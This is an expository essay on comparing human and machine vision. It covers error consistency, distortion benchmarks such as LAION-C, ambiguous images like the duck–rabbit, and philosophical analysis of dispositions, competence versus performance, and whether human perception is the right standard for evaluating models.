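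The researchers then found that the task didn't require processing the whole outline. A network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels reached nearly 90%, apparently by detecting the end of a short line, which occurred only when the outline was open. ResNet-50 still did well when the researchers added short stray lines that made the patch network fail, so it probably used a different method, which remains unknown.

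Another way to look behind accuracy is to check whether two observers fail on the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a measure of this in 2020, called error consistency. It counts two observers as agreeing on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

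error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 80 pictures, error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. In that case they are both wrong on 10 pictures, compared with the 4 expected by chance. A score of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and a score of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

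A model that is as accurate as the person would score 0.375 if it copied the person's result, right or wrong, on 37.5% of pictures and was right or wrong independently on the rest (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*).

Error consistency cannot reach 1 when a person and a model differ in accuracy. If the person is right on 80 of 100 pictures and the model on 95, they can agree on at most 85, which happens when the person also gets wrong all 5 pictures the model gets wrong. The agreement expected by chance is 0.77, so error consistency cannot exceed (0.85 − 0.77) ÷ 0.23, or about 0.35. A model can therefore look less human just because it makes fewer mistakes.

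The score is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that its 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2 even with 400 pictures. When they reanalysed published comparisons of 52 models with people, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between models were too small to be reliable.

### A scale of difficulty based on people

Robustness tests usually grade each distortion on its own scale, so level 3 blur and level 3 noise may not be equally hard. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put distortions on a common scale by measuring how much each one lowers human accuracy. They used published results from people who had sorted pictures into 16 categories, with four people for each type and strength of distortion. They converted each accuracy to its log-odds and calculated

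difficulty score = (average for distorted pictures − average for undistorted pictures) ÷ standard deviation for undistorted pictures

Undistorted pictures had an average log-odds of 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that cuts accuracy to 70% (a log-odds of 0.85) scores about −4.6, whether it is blur, noise or low contrast. One that cuts accuracy to 50% scores about −7.6.

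A statistical clustering method then sorted the conditions into four groups: little or no effect, moderate difficulty, severe difficulty, and human performance no better than chance. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of their model rankings because people's errors there are mostly random, which leaves no pattern for a model to match.

Agreement among people also varies in the other groups, so a model's agreement with people means little unless it is compared with people's agreement with each other. On a similar agreement score, Kang and colleagues found that one person agreed with the majority of the others at 0.37 after a glimpse and at 0.63 when given unlimited time and the question first. A model that scored 0.37 would match people as well as another person does after a glimpse, but much less well under the second condition. Xu and colleagues therefore divided each model's agreement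 with people by people's agreement with each other. They averaged this ratio over error consistency and a second measure, which is based on whether two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models from three families. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbouring regions, while vision transformers can relate distant parts of an image from their first layer. The third family consists of models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The researchers call these vision-language models, although most of them do not write answers.

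| Difficulty for people | Ranking by similarity to human errors |
|---|---|
| Moderate | Caption-trained models and convolutional networks above vision transformers |
| Severe | Caption-trained models and vision transformers above convolutional networks |

No model came close to the level of agreement among people. A single ranking over all distortions would have hidden the change of order, but the cause of that change is uncertain. The scale matches distortions by how difficult they are for people, so the models' accuracies can still differ. Vision transformers were often more accurate than the other families on the easier pictures, which can lower their error consistency through the ceiling described above. The families were also trained on different data, and four people per condition is a small sample.

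### LAION-C

A model may cope with blur because it is robust or because it trained on millions of blurred pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with distortions like those in ImageNet-C. To test models on less familiar distortions, they invented six artificial ones, each with five strengths. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers.

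Nineteen students classified distorted pictures in a dark laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The researchers also tested 58 vision models on the same 16 categories.

The best model roughly matched the best person on the mosaics, on pictures redrawn as bent vertical lines, and on pictures with shifted, glitch-like strips. People still beat every model when the vertical-line distortion was strongest. On stickers, overlaid shapes and a checkerboard of bright and dark squares, the best model was far ahead. Only a few years earlier, people had been much better than models at recognising distorted objects.

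These comparisons use the best human and model scores, so they do not describe a typical person or model. The human maximum is also less certain because luck could raise the top score. Each student completed 600 trials, or only 20 per combination of distortion and strength if the trials were spread evenly.

Practice would change the results too. When Li and colleagues trained one model on the new distortions, its accuracy on stickers rose from 25% to 67%. The students had two warm-up blocks, and nobody knows how much they would have gained from longer training.

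Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues infer that the models succeed by using different strategies from people. That may be right, but when a model is far more accurate than people, the highest possible score is low whatever strategy the model uses.

### Whether people and models doubt the same pictures

People and machines can also be compared by which pictures make them unsure. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, used three collections of pictures that several people had labelled. They measured human uncertainty as the entropy, or spread, of each picture's labels, and applied the same formula to a neural network's probabilities. They tried six ways of estimating the network's uncertainty.

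| Collection | Labels per picture | Highest correlation | After training on the spread of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | About 50 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-N | About 4 to 6 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-16H, with added noise | About 4 to 6 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Mendes and colleagues report statistically significant correlations between human and model uncertainty for CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H. These figures support a weaker statement than their conclusion that there is no clear correlation, though even a correlation of 0.35 means that one kind of uncertainty explains only about 12% of the variation in the other.

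The near-zero result for CIFAR-N may partly reflect a crude measure of human doubt. Five labels can be split in only seven ways, from complete agreement to five different answers, so a picture's entropy can take only seven values. The study also does not report how well the uncertainty of one group of people predicts that of another, which would show how high a correlation was possible.

Fifty people might split evenly between "cat" and "dog" even though each feels certain, so disagreement between people doesn't show how much doubt each person has. Both networks were also ResNets, an old design, so the results may not hold for current models. To find out whether people and a model revise their confidence alike, an evaluator would have to show both the same picture before and after it gets worse and record a confidence rating from each both times.

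### Pictures with two interpretations

The duck–rabbit is a drawing that people can see as either animal. Because it has no single correct answer, it can show how an observer resolves ambiguity without differences in accuracy confounding the results.

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used an image generator to make 300 blends of a duck and a rabbit. People had to choose one animal for each picture. The researchers also tested eight image classifiers, counting only the probabilities for kinds of duck and rabbit so that the classifiers had the same two options. For both, they fitted the curve

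P("rabbit") = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(α − m)))

Here α is the share of rabbit in the generator's instructions, m is the blend at which both answers are equally likely, and β is how sharply the answers change around that point. The classifiers switched to "rabbit" at a lower α than people did, and most switched more sharply. This difference from people is the meaningful result. The halfway blend is only a setting in the generator, so switching further from it does not make the classifiers wrong.

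In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested nine small, older models that answer in text. Because the models might have memorised the famous duck-rabbit drawing, the researchers also generated 50 new pictures designed to look like a duck in one position and a rabbit after a quarter turn. They asked the models to list every animal in each picture.

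Rotating the duck–rabbit by a few degrees changed the preferred answer from duck to rabbit, and 37 to 44 of the new pictures, depending on the model, also reversed at some angle. Adding "It's Easter" to the question made "rabbit" more likely. Such cues had almost no effect when the picture plainly showed only the other animal, so the models were not just repeating the hint. The models usually named only one animal. In the model studied most closely, answers naming both received only about 10% of the probability for the new pictures, even near the angle where the two interpretations were balanced, compared with at least 98% for pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side.

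In published experiments, rotation, language and expectation influence people's reports too, and people typically report one animal at a time. But Takatsuki and colleagues tested no people, so viewing time, wording and answer options differed between the human and model tests, and only the direction of the effects is comparable. People who keep looking at the drawing also see it switch back and forth. The model tests had no equivalent, because each model encoded a fixed picture and gave one report. Takatsuki and colleagues add that similar reports are not evidence of similar experience.

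## Whether test results reveal dispositions like those of people

An evaluator who writes that a model "follows text over images" or "becomes cautious in fog" is making a claim that extends to images the model has never been shown. The claim attributes a disposition to the model, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water even if it never leaves the packet. Tests record only actual responses, so evaluators need an argument to infer a disposition from a score, and a further argument to show that the disposition resembles a person's.

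### The simple analysis and its first counterexample

*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) rejects the obvious definition of a disposition, under which a thing is disposed at a given time to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus at that time. By this definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a model is disposed to abstain in dense fog if it would abstain when given a picture of dense fog. If this definition were right, an evaluator could find out whether the model has this disposition by showing it the picture and recording its answer.

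The philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that cuts the power to a live wire whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live until it is touched, but it would never conduct. A reversed version makes a dead wire live at the moment of contact, so a test would wrongly indicate that the wire had been live all along. Lewis points out that a fast circuit breaker works much like the first version.

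Testing mostly doesn't affect how a perception system with fixed parameters responds later, because processing one input leaves the parameters unchanged. But a system with test-time adaptation updates itself as it processes inputs, so the test can change it. Suppose a car's network misreads foggy images, and an evaluator runs it on 10,000 of them with adaptation switched on. The network adjusts to fog during the test and gets most of them right. The score reflects those adjustments, but a car entering a fog bank starts with the unadapted network.

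Johnston's *How to Speak of the Colors* gives the example of rhodopsin, a light-sensitive chemical in the eye. It is crimson in near darkness, but light bleaches it yellow and then transparent, so the crimson can be seen only in light too weak to bleach it. An evaluator can similarly test a frozen copy of the network before letting another copy adapt.

### Masks

Johnston also describes a fragile glass cup with packing inside that stops it from deforming. The cup would not break if struck, but it is still fragile, because the packing only masks its fragility. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) calls such interference an antidote, after the drugs that save people who have swallowed poison. The poison keeps its power to kill, but the conditions for it to do so are missing.

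A forced choice can likewise mask a tendency to abstain. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, an older open model, on 83 ambiguous pictures, including the duck–rabbit and the Necker cube, a wireframe drawing that can be seen from above or below. The first prompts were neutral, such as "What is in this image?", and the model produced 40 captions for each picture. For ten of the pictures, at least 95% of the captions mentioned neither interpretation. The captions for one Necker cube, for instance, always described it as just a drawing of a cube.

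Agate then asked about the same ten pictures in the form "Is this an X or a Y?", and the model chose an interpretation for all ten. For seven pictures, at least 70% of the answers gave the same interpretation. For the other three, all Necker cubes, the answers split almost evenly. An evaluator who recorded only one answer per picture would have missed this split and wrongly concluded that the model had a firm interpretation of the cubes.

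The images had not changed, so the change of prompt must explain why the model committed to one interpretation. But calling the neutral captions "abstention" overstates what they show, because "a cube" is a complete and correct answer to the question of what is in the picture, and most people would probably say the same. A third prompt that offered "it could be either" would show whether the model is cautious about the two interpretations or whether the neutral question just doesn't raise them.

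Agate also used a second network to break the image encoder's output into separate features. In 50 of 69 ambiguous pictures, features for both interpretations were active at once. Agate concludes that the model commits to one interpretation later, in the language model. However, a set of features counted as active if it exceeded its median level on pictures of the other interpretation, so up to half of all ordinary duck pictures could count as activating the rabbit features. This threshold is less likely to explain the duck–rabbit result, where both sets of features were active in all 12 pictures. Artificially strengthening the rabbit features also turned a third of the duck–rabbit captions into rabbit captions, but the same method never made the model commit to one interpretation of a drawing that people can see as a young or an old woman.

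One reply to the problem of masks is to describe the disposition more exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reports that some philosophers defend the simple analysis by saying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, not simply when struck. By the same reasoning, LLaVA has one disposition for open questions and another for forced choices, and neither masks the other.

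This is often the best way to report a result, but Bird explains why it cannot be a complete answer. Nobody can list every antidote in advance, and a complete list would not help, because an antidote to one poison may not work against another. Dimercaprol, for example, works against arsenic but not against cobra venom. If a person takes dimercaprol and then dies of a cobra bite, the venom killed them even though an antidote to some poison was present, so "kills in the absence of any antidote to any poison" does not describe the case. An evaluator who writes "abstains in fog unless the prompt interferes" has the same problem, because some prompts interfere with one model's abstentions and not with another's, as the fog study found for the wording "I don't know".

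It also matters whether an intervention changes the disposition or only masks it. Bird's example is an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. He stops being irascible for a while if he takes a drug that makes him placid, but he is as irascible as before if he only bites his tongue. Retraining a model to abstain is more like the drug, and a standing instruction to abstain is more like biting the tongue, since a customer who deletes the instruction may get the old behaviour back.

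### Imitations

Lewis borrows a story about someone who hates styrofoam. Whenever this person hears a styrofoam dish being struck, he comes and tears it apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it hardly seems fragile.

A memorised answer can imitate perception, as VI-Probe found when GPT-5 did well on familiar illusions but badly on altered ones. As with the styrofoam dish, the expected response comes about through the wrong process, although the styrofoam hater is outside the dish, while the memorised answer comes from the model's own parameters.

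Whether it matters how a system reaches its answer depends on what is being claimed about the system. Lewis suggests that "fragile" refers to breaking by a certain direct and standard process, but that "lethal virus" does not refer to killing by such a process. HIV kills mainly by disabling the body's defences so that other infections can do the damage, and people still call it lethal. Similarly, a system that only recalls that dogs have four legs still gives the right number of legs for ordinary dogs. The claim that it counts the legs it is shown is more like "fragile", because it specifies a process, and only pictures with the number of legs altered can test it.

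An apparent disposition can also come from a separate component. In another of Lewis's examples, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but his very big brother will deal with anyone who bothers him, so the dangerous disposition is the brother's. Similarly, if a separate quality check rejects every foggy image before it reaches a VLM, the combined system abstains in fog, but the VLM itself may have no such tendency. Anyone who installs the VLM without the check loses that protection.

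### The argument from a score to a human-like disposition

Someone who concludes from a test that a model revises its answers as people do, and is right to, relies on four premises:

1. The test cases represent the circumstances that the claim is about.
2. The recorded output expresses how the system responds to the evidence.
3. When a machine and a person show the same pattern, it has a similar basis in both.
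4. The human pattern is the right standard.

A test can support some of these and not others. Any claim about a disposition requires the first two, a claim about likeness to people also requires the third, and a claim that the likeness is good also requires the fourth.

### Cases nobody tested

The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a definition that looks much more like a test score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A few cases involving finks or masks are then not counterexamples, and one thing can be more strongly disposed than another.

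The proportion depends on how one weights the cases. In the fog study, Qwen3-VL-2B abstained 85% of the time at one visibility when the option to abstain was worded one way, and 53% of the time when it was worded another way. Its overall rate is 69% if both wordings are equally common in use, but about 56% if nine users in ten choose the second. The model is the same in both calculations, so there seems to be no single answer to how cautious it is.

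An evaluator can reply by specifying what the system will be used for. Someone testing a car for one city can find out how often fog of each thickness occurs there and weight the results to match. The claim then covers only that city. Lewis himself grants that the simple analysis remains true as a rough generalisation, because most fragile things would break if struck. A rough generalisation may be enough for an engineer who knows the range of conditions it covers.

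Passing every test does not rule out rare failures. If a system fails on a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A run of 300 foggy pictures without an error is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, even assuming the evaluator drew the pictures at random from the fog the car will drive in.

A result for one network also may not hold for others. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* gives the example of a network that relies on texture because of a bias in its training images. That network's reliance on texture would not show that neural networks in general see differently from people.

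### What a system does and what it can do

The second premise fails when something prevents a system from showing what it can do. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers used puppet shows instead, babies looked longer at floating objects than at objects resting on a surface, so they apparently expected unsupported things to fall.

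Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: put human limits on machines, put machine limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, human vision is sharp and colourful only near the centre of the gaze, while a network usually receives an image that is equally sharp everywhere. A classifier may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas people can usually give any answer they like.

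In an experiment by Zhou and Firestone, people could answer only with labels, as image classifiers do. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reports that they showed people meaningless patterns to which networks had confidently given labels such as "armadillo". People had to guess which label a machine would choose, and they did well above chance on most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks judge what a picture looks like much as people do, but cannot separate what something looks like from what it is. A classifier whose only outputs are object names cannot report "noise that looks a bit like an armadillo".

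The objection to this is that a defender can excuse any failure as a performance problem. Firestone answers that researchers can remove the supposed obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the competence for language.

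Comparative psychologists have long dealt with the same problem. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* concludes that when one species outperforms another, something in the test situation is often the cause.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two forms of anthropocentric bias in language-model research in 2024. One is to treat a failed test as proof that a system lacks competence, without checking whether an incidental demand of the test caused the failure. The other is to deny a system's competence because it succeeds by a method people do not use. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a related mistake, "anthropofabulation", which is scoring a nonhuman against an inflated picture of what people can do. An evaluator who assumes that people always notice a fifth leg, without testing anyone, has made this mistake.

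A system's underlying competence doesn't always excuse poor performance. A classifier trained on LLaVA-OneVision's image encoder could detect the fifth leg on most animals, but the full model still answered "four". Researchers can sometimes extract information from a system that the system itself can't yet use. For safety, actual performance is often what matters, because a car may hit a pedestrian its perception system didn't report, even if the system would have reported them under a better prompt.

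### The same pattern with a different basis

Two things can have the same disposition from different causes. Arsenic and cobra venom, for example, are both poisonous, but for different chemical reasons. So claiming only that a model and a person both keep the right answer in light fog doesn't require the third premise.

The basis of a shared pattern starts to matter when someone uses the pattern to predict new cases. Arsenic and venom are both poisonous but have different antidotes, and similarly, a person and a network that agree in one set of conditions can disagree in another. Funke and colleagues trained a network to recognise closed outlines, and it did better than people until the lines changed colour. Error consistency, which measures whether the two make errors on the same pictures, helps somewhat, but two different processes can fail on the same pictures because those pictures are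 hard.

The strongest evidence Buckner discusses that networks classify pictures on a different basis from people comes from a group led by Andrew Ilyas. The group trained networks only on adversarial examples, and those networks then did well on ordinary pictures. When the group removed the fragile features from the training pictures, the networks resisted attack better but classified ordinary pictures less accurately. So the features that make networks vulnerable seem to carry information about what is in a picture, even though people cannot see them.

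Buckner mainly asks whether this makes the networks better observers or just strange ones. Some useful signals are artefacts, meaning that the instrument produces them. For example, a lens flare, a streak that forms inside a camera lens, is a fairly good sign of a bright light nearby, but nobody would count it as part of the scene. Buckner also mentions the Gibbs phenomenon, the false ripples that appear next to a sharp edge when one rebuilds a signal from a limited number of smooth waves. He argues that researchers need a theory of which features are real but invisible to people and which are artefacts of deep learning.

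A network that uses lens flare to detect headlights will probably get worse with a better lens, while one that uses a faint but real property of headlights should keep working. Recording the same scene with a different camera would help an evaluator tell the two apart, although a real feature can also disappear if the new camera records less detail.

In principle, a defender of the third premise can fairly argue that if a model and people agree on accuracy, errors, confidence and the effects of many unrelated changes, they probably share a basis, because coincidence would be a poor explanation. However, no model in the comparisons of errors came close to the agreement among people.

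### Whether people are the right standard

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also show similar errors and uncertainty. They argue for testing for human-likeness mainly where no answer is objectively correct, such as whether a remark is funny. They note that copying human errors may be counterproductive where a correct answer exists.

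Perceptual questions usually have a correct answer. Burge argues in *Entitlement* that a perceptual state fails as perception whenever it is inaccurate, even if the inaccuracy is useful. A detector that reports every pedestrian as two metres closer than they are might make a car safer, but its reports are still wrong. Burge is writing about minds, and a camera system may not have perceptual states in his sense. But engineers build these systems to report on their surroundings, so we can judge whether the reports are accurate without comparing the systems to people.

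The right revision also depends on the sensor. Darkness undercuts a report based on sight but barely affects radar. Suppose a camera system is right about pedestrians 95% of the time by day and 60% at night, while a radar system is right 90% of the time in both. By Pollock's rule, a reason has strength 2(p − 0.5), where p is the probability that the report is right, so nightfall should cut the strength of the camera's report from 0.9 to 0.2 and leave the radar's at 0.8. A radar system whose confidence fell as low at night as a person's would be revising wrongly. On a street full of metal surfaces that create radar ghosts, the radar system should lower its confidence, but a person looking at the same street should not.

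### People have no single way of revising

Even for sight alone, "as people do" can mean more than one thing. Someone who measures the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion will judge that they are equal, but the lines will still look unequal. For that person, "Which line is longer?" and "Which line looks longer?" have different right answers, so an evaluator has to decide before scoring whether a model should match the person's judgement or how the lines look to them.

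Researchers disagree about how far beliefs can affect perception. In 2016, Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that there was no convincing evidence that beliefs, desires or emotions change what people see, despite hundreds of studies reporting such effects. In one well-known line of research, people wearing heavy backpacks judged hills to be steeper. The effect disappeared when another research group told volunteers that the backpack held equipment for measuring muscle activity, so the earlier volunteers had probably guessed what the researchers expected and adjusted their answers.

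Other evidence that beliefs affect what people see is harder to dismiss. People asked to adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey tend to make it slightly blue, as if cancelling a yellow that is no longer there. Firestone and Scholl's side can answer that the visual system may have learned the usual colour of bananas without help from beliefs. The evidence does not show which explanation is right.

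The same question is easier to answer for LLaVA because its image encoder processes the picture without the prompt. Changing the prompt's wording therefore cannot alter the encoding, so any effect must occur later. Other models combine words and images earlier, so an evaluator cannot assume this about them.

People's judgements also fall short of what their evidence supports. In a 2018 review, *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected many such cases, including badly placed thresholds for answering "yes", poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and confidence that does not match accuracy. Studies commonly find that people adjust too little when the prior probability of one answer rises.

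The probability that the grey smudge is a pedestrian should drop from 80% to 17% when pedestrians become rare. An observer who shifted only half as far as they should, measured in log-odds, would end up at 48%. A model that matched this observer perfectly would be human-like, but its estimate would be far too high.

Rahnev and Denison think the argument over whether people are optimal has become unhelpful, and they want models that explain how people make perceptual decisions across many tasks. They do not conclude that people are generally bad at perception. Ernst and Banks's volunteers, for example, combined sight and touch about as well as anyone could.

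People also differ from each other. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people about items from nine published tests of social and common-sense reasoning, and the participants' answers agreed with the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. Those tests used text, but people also differ in what they see. The photograph known as The Dress looks blue and black to some people and white and gold to others, so an average of the two groups would not describe what anyone in either group sees.

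### What human comparison is good for

People are still a useful comparison, because much of the best testing started with human vision. Vision scientists devised the illusions, the colour-matching tasks and the conflicts between sight and touch that evaluators now give to machines, and each came with an account of what the observer has to work out. Evaluators could also borrow from the puppet shows for babies and look for a response that doesn't depend on answering a question.

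Human likeness is also useful when people and machines work together. Ying and colleagues argue that people can more easily predict a system that reasons and errs as they do. A driver who has to take over from a car would benefit if the car's confidence dropped in roughly the situations where the driver expects it to. This is a reason to communicate uncertainty in a way that people understand, but a radar system's confidence still shouldn't drop in the dark, because darkness doesn't affect radar.

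Human success mainly shows that a task can be done. Models got only half of CounterCount's altered pictures right, which could have meant that the pictures were unclear, but people scored 97.5%, so nearly all of the pictures were clear enough to answer correctly. Human failure is much weaker evidence that a task can't be done. People did no better than chance on SNAP's darkest photographs, but one model still named most of the objects.
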